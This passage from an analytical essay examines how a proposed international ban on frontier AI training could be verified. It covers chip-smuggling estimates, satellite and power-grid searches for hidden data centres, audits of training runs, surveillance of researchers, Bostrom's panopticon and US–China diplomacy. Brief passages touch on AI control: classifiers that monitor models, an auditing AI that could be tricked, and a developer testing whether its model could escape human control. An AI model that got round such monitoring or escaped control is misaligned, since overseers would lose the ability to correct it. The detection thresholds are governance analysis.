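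Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with prosecutors' and journalists' reports of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for doubtful allegations and undetected cases to give a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers on China's grey market by what each sells, and gives 700,000. It is reassuring that the two estimates are close, but both ranges are very wide, and the first relies on a guess about how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

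Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total to date at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, about as much power as a million H100s draw with their servers. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip industry, and much of the evidence for this figure is private.

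Some of the public evidence of smuggling comes from customs records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap gives investigators a good reason to look at the route, but it doesn't prove that smugglers moved $3 billion of AI chips, because two countries' figures rarely match and the category includes ordinary servers.

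Even counting the chips of a known owner can be difficult. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company at the US government's request. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if no chips were ever missing, a treaty's inspectors could hardly accept an audit that left about 50,000 unaccounted for, even temporarily.

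Electricity data can expose implausible chip purchases. In another case Grunewald describes, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. Better checks on buyers might have stopped many of these sales without any new technology.

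A treaty would have one large advantage over the export controls. Selling the restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so smugglers have to deceive the authorities only until the chips arrive. If China had signed a ban, its police would be looking for the chips too. But a government that secretly wanted to break the treaty would have far more resources than a smuggler, and might control the police responsible for the search.

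The export controls also show why knowing where a chip is isn't enough. Chinese companies can rent chips in Southeast Asian data centres over the internet, which has generally been legal. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of the AI computing power China uses. Inspectors enforcing a ban on training would also have to know who was using a chip and for what.

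### Searching for hidden data centres

Governments joining a treaty would first declare the chips in their territory. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other has left some out, so their intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared chips.

Sales records are a good start. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, mostly from public information. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Finding the buildings is harder. Epoch AI has located facilities that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

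Satellites let one country search another without its permission. Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, which is unusually big for the size of the building. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts.

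Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for power and appearance and assumes, as above, that chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100s at one site | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | Nothing distinctive |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building |
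| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | The same on a much larger scale |

Satellites become unreliable at finding sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips, but about 1,000 chips are enough to break MIRI's ban in a month. In a year, a site just too small for Clymer's program, with about 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak, could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 130 times the ban's threshold.

Electricity records can narrow the search if power companies cooperate. Data centres draw a large, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less after hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers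 use at least as much electricity as a data centre of that size. Cryptocurrency mines are also hard to tell apart from data centres, because their load is just as steady.

Whistleblowers, spies and interviews can reveal what can't be seen from outside. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start using these methods within a year. They would probably work best against big projects, since a small site employs fewer people who might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) also propose questioning the companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. Infrared images could point to suspicious buildings for inspectors to visit.

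Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such a search would find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. They could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They give no single probability of finding a secret site, and they admit that the 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's study alone. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better with methods they don't publish.

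Combining methods improves the odds of finding a hidden site. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a site, and their successes were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.6³, or about 22%. But they are not fully independent, because a small site is harder to find by every method, as is computation spread over many places.

If the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to do this search only once. Hidden chips generally last several years, and their owners would have no legal way to replace them. But in the meantime, better training methods would let the owners train more capable models on those chips each year. That is a good reason to start early, while the hidden stock is probably still small.

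### Monitored sites

Scher and colleagues propose moving the chips that are found into monitored sites, a step that none of the other seven proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare includes. This would be expensive and disruptive for anyone with more than 16 chips in a basement or university laboratory. It would be much less so for the big cloud companies, because their chips are already in large data centres that inspectors could monitor in place. Gathering the chips lets inspectors watch them more cheaply and cut the power to a whole site from one point.

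To check the sites themselves, inspectors can borrow methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest using cameras like the agency's, which show any tampering when inspectors check them. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

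These methods already exist and can give good assurance that nobody has added or removed chips. But on their own they show little about what the chips are computing.

### Telling training from inference

MIRI's treaty lets people keep using existing AI, so inspectors need to distinguish inference from training. The two usually differ in power use and network traffic, and measuring these can give inspectors some idea of which is happening. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, because each chip needs the others' results before it can continue. In inference, small groups of chips can answer separate questions. Several proposals would also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which hampers large-scale training more than inference.

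The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which is inference. Inspectors may not be able to tell such a run from a busy commercial service by power use and network traffic alone, so they would also need records of what the chips did.

One way to check those records is to rerun part of the work. A developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals during training, together with the code and data. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the computation on machines they trust, and compare the results. If they repeat 1% of the intervals and the developer has falsified 300, the chance of catching at least one is

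1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inspectors could check a very large run using a small fraction of the computing power it required. They would still have to check that the declared work accounted for all the time the chips were running, since a developer could report one run accurately and leave out another.

These checks give inspectors access to valuable secrets, including companies' training methods and perhaps military work. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks as a drawback of the treaty. Researchers are developing cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove what it had trained without handing over the model or data, but a treaty between rival powers could not yet rely on them.

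Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace much of the inspectors' work. A chip might keep a secure record of its computations, or stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed its licence. Nvidia's new requirement shows that a manufacturer can get many customers to accept tracking software, but checking a chip's location is much easier than verifying what it is used for when a determined state is trying to hide it. Scher and colleagues propose putting inspectors on site from the start while engineers develop mechanisms that owners can't tamper with. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features, and external devices may not be able to make up for that in every case.

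Koopmanschap and Barten are nevertheless confident about chips in monitored sites, because inspectors can switch off any whose use they can't verify and then check that they stay off. This assumes that the host government lets them, which the paper doesn't discuss. If it does, the ban could still work with poor methods for verifying use, but inspectors would have to shut down chips that were only running a translation service or helping doctors read scans. Governments whose citizens relied on those services would have a strong reason to settle for weaker checks.

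## Watching people and restricting research

Much AI research takes too little hardware for chip inspectors to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100s, or with about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform that many FLOP in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size. MIRI's draft treaty, of which Scher is the lead author, would let anyone keep sixteen H100s.

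Governments that want to stop this research therefore have to watch people too. They could watch only those able to advance the most capable AI, probably tens of thousands worldwide, or watch everybody. Watching everybody makes sense only if people with ordinary computers could build something dangerous. The two options differ so much in cost and danger that arguing for or against surveillance in general makes little sense.

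### How many people could do the work

Scher and colleagues give rough numbers for the groups a government might watch:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

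The figure of 5,000 combines the 2,708 contributors listed in reports on six leading models with an allowance for companies that publish no such list. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter.

Banning frontier research would deter most researchers. Scher guesses that the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls this speculative. Out of 30,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists 199 authors, so even 300 would be enough for a serious project if they could find one another and get enough chips without attracting attention.

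### Interviews, auditors and informants

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains where the limits are and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do research that is now restricted, with someone from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. They could also track where these people work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A ban on AI research would also put many specialists out of work, and well-paid jobs may keep them out of secret projects more reliably than occasional interviews.

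Known AI companies are easier to watch. Auditors could work in their offices, much as the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would rely mainly on an AI program that reads a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only possible violations, so that inspectors wouldn't have to see the company's secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the program received all of the code and that nobody had tricked it. For the riskiest work, Scher suggests secure rooms where staff may not bring personal devices.

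Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful for finding secret projects. The draft treaty would void contracts that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum. Scher suggests that governments could also pay informants, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Police could run sting operations, for example by posing as recruiters for an illegal laboratory. Lie detectors are a weaker tool because scientists have not established that they work for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff. A bad result could therefore at most suggest whom to question further.

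Small groups would also have to test promising methods at scale, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A group whose own cluster is too small would need a monitored one, where inspectors could examine the training code for methods discovered after the ban. This is probably the best check on rogue academics, but it wouldn't stop a government with a large hidden data centre.

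The draft provides for a challenge inspection when there is credible evidence against a particular site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year. But the council's decisions have to be unanimous, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, countries have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that no government has ever demanded one.

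### How the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban on research can fail. The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. The convention did not allow inspections, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*.

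In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), it had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with probably another 15,000 at the Defence Ministry's own facilities. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a lower estimate of 25,000 to 32,000 people for the whole programme. Even this lower estimate is several times the technical staff of today's top AI companies. Before 1985, the programme had intercontinental missiles ready to carry plague.

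Western governments made little effort to detect the Soviet programme. Davis describes how they closed intelligence desks and moved experts to other work after the convention. Even after anthrax was released in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, a senior British official described the threat from biological weapons as nebulous. The full scale of the programme became known only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. By then it had run for nearly two decades. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that high-level Russian officials have since gone back to calling it purely defensive. The official documents are still classified.

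The case allows a crude estimate of how often insiders talk. If the programme had an average of 25,000 staff during the 17 years from the treaty's signing to the first of these defections, it took 425,000 person-years to produce one major defector. A secret AI project with 500 people would accumulate 2,500 person-years in five years. At the Soviet rate, its chance of losing someone important in that time would be

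2,500 / 425,000 ≈ 0.6%.

The Soviet Union made it very hard for such people to leave, and a treaty that offers asylum and rewards should get many more to come forward. If people were a hundred times as likely to do so, the chance would be about 45%. One historical case can't give a reliable rate, but this is a good reason not to depend on whistleblowers alone. Those who do come forward may also know little. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about top-level decisions.

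An AI treaty with inspections, chip tracking and protection for informants would be far stronger than the 1972 convention. Inspections might also reduce the temptation to cheat. Soviet leaders, according to Davis, didn't believe that the United States had given up its own biological weapons. Inspectors could have shown them that it had. But inspections don't guarantee compliance. Iraq claimed to have ended its biological weapons programme in 1991, but United Nations inspectors believed that it preserved the capability until 1995. A secret AI project could also be much smaller than Biopreparat.

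### When AI does the research

Interviews and employment records are useful only while AI research depends on people. Scher points out that a secret project now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI can do most of the work. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on a home computer.

Governments could respond by monitoring the AI itself. On monitored chips, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) could check everything that models read and write for signs of restricted research. AI companies already do this for other prohibited uses. Scher notes that people have fewer moral and legal objections to intensive monitoring of AI than of humans. However, checking every request also means reading users' private conversations. Scher would keep the process automatic and involve human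 reviewers only when necessary. That would protect privacy to some extent, but the surveillance would still cover everyone who uses AI instead of a few thousand specialists.

Governments could instead prevent AI from becoming good at AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring low scores on tests of research ability. Such limits would ruin one of the most valuable uses of AI, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. A third approach would allow chips to run only approved models. Similar technology has a poor record of preventing people from copying films and music, and people's unmonitored computers would be exempt. These difficulties are one reason Scher and colleagues want an early halt, since controls on inference would have to be more invasive than controls on training.

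### When ordinary computers are enough

Better training methods would eventually make home computers a problem too. A gaming computer a tenth as fast as an H100, running all year at 40% of its peak speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's ban starts. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a year of training on that computer will match a run at today's limit in about six years. If a research ban slows the improvement to 1.5 times a year, this will take more than sixteen years.

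Nobody knows whether a run of that size would be dangerous by itself. But the calculation shows that the main benefit of watching researchers is that it could delay by a decade the point at which governments might want to watch everyone. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty is meant to keep governments from facing that choice, so it includes no plan for what to do if they face it anyway.

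### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is the most detailed description of a system for watching everyone. It is named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. Bostrom intended it as a defence against technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction, which are an extreme case of the vulnerable world hypothesis.

In Bostrom's hypothetical system, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask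 for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest people who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how governments could use such a system.

To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags.

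The tags would capture what people typed and what was on their screens, so they could catch someone writing illegal AI code at home even if that person used encryption. They would be much less useful against a government that excused its own scientists from wearing them, or against AI that did the research without human help.

### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1% of GDP. The $140 is a supposition about future prices, and Bostrom doesn't break it down. With today's population of about 8.3 billion, the total is

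8.3 × 10⁹ × $140 ≈ $1.16 trillion a year.

World GDP is now roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the tags would cost about 0.97% of it. The same calculation for 2019, when the article appeared, gives about 1.2%. Bostrom's claim was correct for that year only if one adjusts GDP for lower prices in poorer countries. That adjustment would bring today's figure below 0.6%. The burden would be much heavier for poor countries. In a country with a GDP of $1,000 per person, the tags would cost 14% of GDP, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system.

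Bostrom thinks a surveillance system could pay for itself by almost eliminating many crimes, which would save money on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as described.

The computing seems affordable. Suppose the AI examines one image per second from each tag, using a small model with 2 billion weights that divides each image into 256 tokens. At about two operations per weight for each token, an image takes about 10¹² operations. Doing this for everyone would take around 21 million H100s running at 40% of peak speed, or about two-fifths of the world's present stock of AI chips. At 2025 prices, these chips would cost some $660 billion, or about $20 per person a year if they lasted four years. The tags, networks, storage and staff would cost extra. But the same chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in two minutes if they were all used for one training run,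 so whoever controlled them would have an excellent chance of building the superintelligence that the surveillance was supposed to prevent.

No present state comes close to such coverage. China has several hundred million surveillance cameras by most estimates, but these mostly watch streets and other shared spaces rather than the places where people train AI models. International inspection systems are much smaller. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses about 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, according to Scher and colleagues. Earlier police states had to rely on people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for 16 million citizens. At that ratio, about one for every 180 people, monitoring the whole world would require 46 million staff. AI could make most of them unnecessary, which would remove a practical limit on surveillance that has protected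 people until now.

### False alarms

Even a very accurate classifier makes many mistakes if it watches enough people. If it wrongly flags one person in 100,000 each day, then among 8 billion people it produces

8 × 10⁹ / 10⁵ = 80,000 false alerts a day.

An error rate of one in 1,000 produces 8 million errors. The table also gives the figures for 30,000 AI researchers and the world's roughly 47 million professional software developers.

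| People watched | False alerts a day at 1 in 100,000 | False alerts a day at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 47 million | 470 | 47,000 |
| 8 billion | 80,000 | 8 million |

The number of reviewers isn't the main problem. If each alert takes ten minutes, an officer can handle 48 in an eight-hour day, so 8 million alerts a day would need about 167,000 officers on duty, far fewer than the East German ratio implies. Bostrom's citizen panels would be less practical because a hundred people would have to watch each recording, which comes to 800 million viewings a day, or one for every ten people on Earth.

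Finding the few real threats among the false alerts is much harder. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each did something detectable once a year, there would be about 22 real alerts a day. False alerts would outnumber them by more than 3,600 to one at the lower error rate and by about 365,000 to one at the higher. Officers who almost never saw a real threat would probably become careless.

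Illegal AI research could be especially hard to recognise. Building a bomb requires unusual materials, but someone working on a forbidden training method looks like any other programmer. The classifier would have to analyse what the code does, and most of the people it wrongly flagged would be professional programmers. If only 30,000 researchers were monitored, inspectors could investigate every alert properly, even at the higher error rate.

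### The danger of tyranny

After presenting the panopticon in a TED talk, Bostrom told the student newspaper Cherwell that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and acknowledged "massive risks" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). Bostrom's article mentions several risks. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew that everything they did was on record might become more cautious and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible. The article doesn't weigh these dangers against the benefits, so it doesn't establish whether surveillance would make the world safer overall.

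Bostrom's argument requires the power to stop acts that almost everyone opposes, such as destroying a city, but the surveillance tags he describes would work equally well against strikes, protests and opposition parties. A government responsible for preventing the end of the world could easily see its opponents as a threat to humanity. It would also have a motive to keep dangerous technologies for itself, and using AI, which doesn't tire or defect as human enforcers can, could make that government very hard to remove.

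One compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance but leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. The design could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone used the system, and reveal only the information needed for each decision. Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a harsher one begun in a panic. That could be true if a panic is coming anyway, but otherwise the careful project only creates a new danger.

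Surveillance might even create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though the idea is plausible. Bostrom's own reasoning suggests the effect would be limited. If halving the number of such people cuts the risk by only 5–10%, doubling their number should not add much more than that. Ćirković would prefer to map which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies so that governments could deal with those, which is closer to MIRI's research ban than to tags for everyone.

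MIRI's proposal has milder versions of the same problems. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, but they argue that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous for freedom. They expect that without a treaty, a private company, perhaps with government help, would build superintelligence under little public oversight. If its makers could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic, military and technological power. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance.

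This is a strong reply if superintelligence is near. If it is a long way off, or impossible, people would live under the surveillance for years and get little in return. The reply also supports only the limited surveillance that MIRI proposes. Interviewing 30,000 specialists is a modest intrusion if it prevents a dictatorship of ten people, but a panopticon could itself lead to a dictatorship.

Scher separately warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest in countries without independent courts, such as China, whose participation is essential to the treaty. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. But the draft treaty also lets its technical body widen the definition of restricted research unless the Executive Council vetoes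 the change. Surveillance that began with a few thousand AI developers could therefore spread to chip designers, programmers and students without a new treaty. Other countries could object at a review conference every three years, but only the council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, could amend the agreement.

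## Getting governments to agree

The United States and China would sign a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into data centres only if each wanted a halt more than it wanted to win the race, and believed the other did too. As of the end of 2026, neither government has asked for a halt, though the two have begun to talk about the risks of AI.

### Why rivals race

Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with invented numbers shows how it works and what could change it.

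Two rival states each decide whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that wins the race gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so on average these gains and losses cancel out. But a race by one state also carries a risk *p* of a catastrophe that costs both states 100. If both race, they cut corners, and the risk rises to 1.5*p*. One state's expected scores are then:

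- racing alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*
- holding while the rival races: −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*
- racing against a racing rival: −150*p*

| This state | Its rival | Score if *p* is 2% | Score if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds | 7.8 | −1 |
| Holds | Races | −11.8 | −19 |
| Races | Races | −3 | −15 |

If both governments put the risk at 2%, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score −3, when they could have scored 0 by both holding back. If they put it at 10%, each should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but should race if it expects its rival to race, since −15 is better than −19. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the risk passes *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. Above about 17%, a government should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in adds more danger than the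 chance of winning is worth.

Inspectors have a harder job at 2% than at 10%. At 10%, neither government wants to cheat a rival that is holding back, so inspectors only need to reassure each government that the other is doing so. Holding back is the better choice as long as a government thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the other is secretly racing. At 2%, both governments are tempted to cheat, and inspectors have to catch a cheat early enough for the other side to rejoin the race. If they succeed with probability *d*, the expected gain from cheating is 7.8(1 − *d*) − 3*d*, which is negative once *d* exceeds about 72%. Three search methods that each had a 40% chance of exposing a hidden site would together just pass that threshold, at 78%, but only if their failures were independent.

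Agreement would also be easier if winning the race were worth less. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers by specialists in AI and security. In one, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could never test a first strike that had to destroy every weapon. Suppose this reduces the value of winning from 10 to 2, and losing is worth −2. Holding back then becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back once the risk reaches about 2%, instead of 9%. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might still attack first.

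Beliefs about the risk vary widely. ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic sees a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The same month, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". In the example, someone with the researcher's beliefs would sign a verifiable treaty, while someone with the president's would try to evade it.

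Restraint is harder for real governments than the table suggests. Their leaders may care more about the next election than about a disaster in ten years, and the companies that lobby them share in the gains from winning but would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. A halt also means giving up useful AI, a loss that the score of 0 doesn't include.

### How much time a partial halt would buy

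Scher and colleagues at MIRI want a halt that could last for decades. If the United States stopped alone, it would gain far less time. If China still has about 10% of the world's AI chips, it owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. Just 2% of that computing power could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, more than most of this year's Claude models took to train. An American halt would therefore delay superintelligence by roughly the time Chinese developers need to catch up, plus the extra time they would need to advance without American work to learn from.

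American companies already worry about this. ABC News reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed his company's development, saying that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. Such slowdowns may make individual models safer, but a company can end its slowdown whenever a rival gets too close.

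A halt by both the United States and China would delay superintelligence for longer, since they have most of the chips and nearly all the leading developers. But the rest of the world would still have about 18% of the chips, or 9 million H100-equivalents on the same assumptions. A country with only 10,000 of them would need almost ten months today for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then in two years it could reach the same capability with a run of about a month. It would also need experts, but it could hire some of the many American and Chinese experts who would lose their jobs under a ban.

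These countries would start well behind, so the delay might be several years, but it is unlikely to be decades unless they join the ban or lose access to chips. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would be valuable mainly because the two could then press everyone else to sign.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

President Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as its seventh item, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

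The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list still uses the term "AI". The American name is misleading because officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems already on sale. Neither government promised not to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

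Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still gave no starting date in remarks released on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He said the governments also planned to share good practice in testing advanced models before release.

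The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. But analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the new working groups were important because they could keep disputes from escalating. That view is reasonable, since a hotline can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who meet regularly could later negotiate something more ambitious. A hotline can't show either government whether the other is secretly training a model, though.

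Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The one line on AI in China's account calls for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that they wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what those would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

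The most concrete result was that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. Thorbecke calls the agreement the "lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". It also does nothing to prevent superintelligence, since a government could keep the promise while training any model it liked.

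The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

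### Does China want to slow down?

Xi's calls for cooperation are weak evidence that China would accept a halt. The country that is behind gains the most when everyone stops, and it can promise human control without giving anything up. Thorbecke notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats from AI as American fearmongering.

Some Chinese actions are more informative. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to examine whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. The government's new AI safety framework, released in September, covers loss of control, and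 officials plan a law covering AI systems from development to use. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, says that AI that improves itself will require international cooperation.

None of these companies has agreed to stop making its models more capable. But Thorbecke argues convincingly that the Communist Party is unlikely to tolerate machines that could threaten its hold on power. In the payoff example, a government's choice depends on how much it fears losing control, and a party that wants to control everything may fear it a great deal. That fear would give China a selfish reason to accept a halt, which is more dependable than goodwill.

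### The rest of the world

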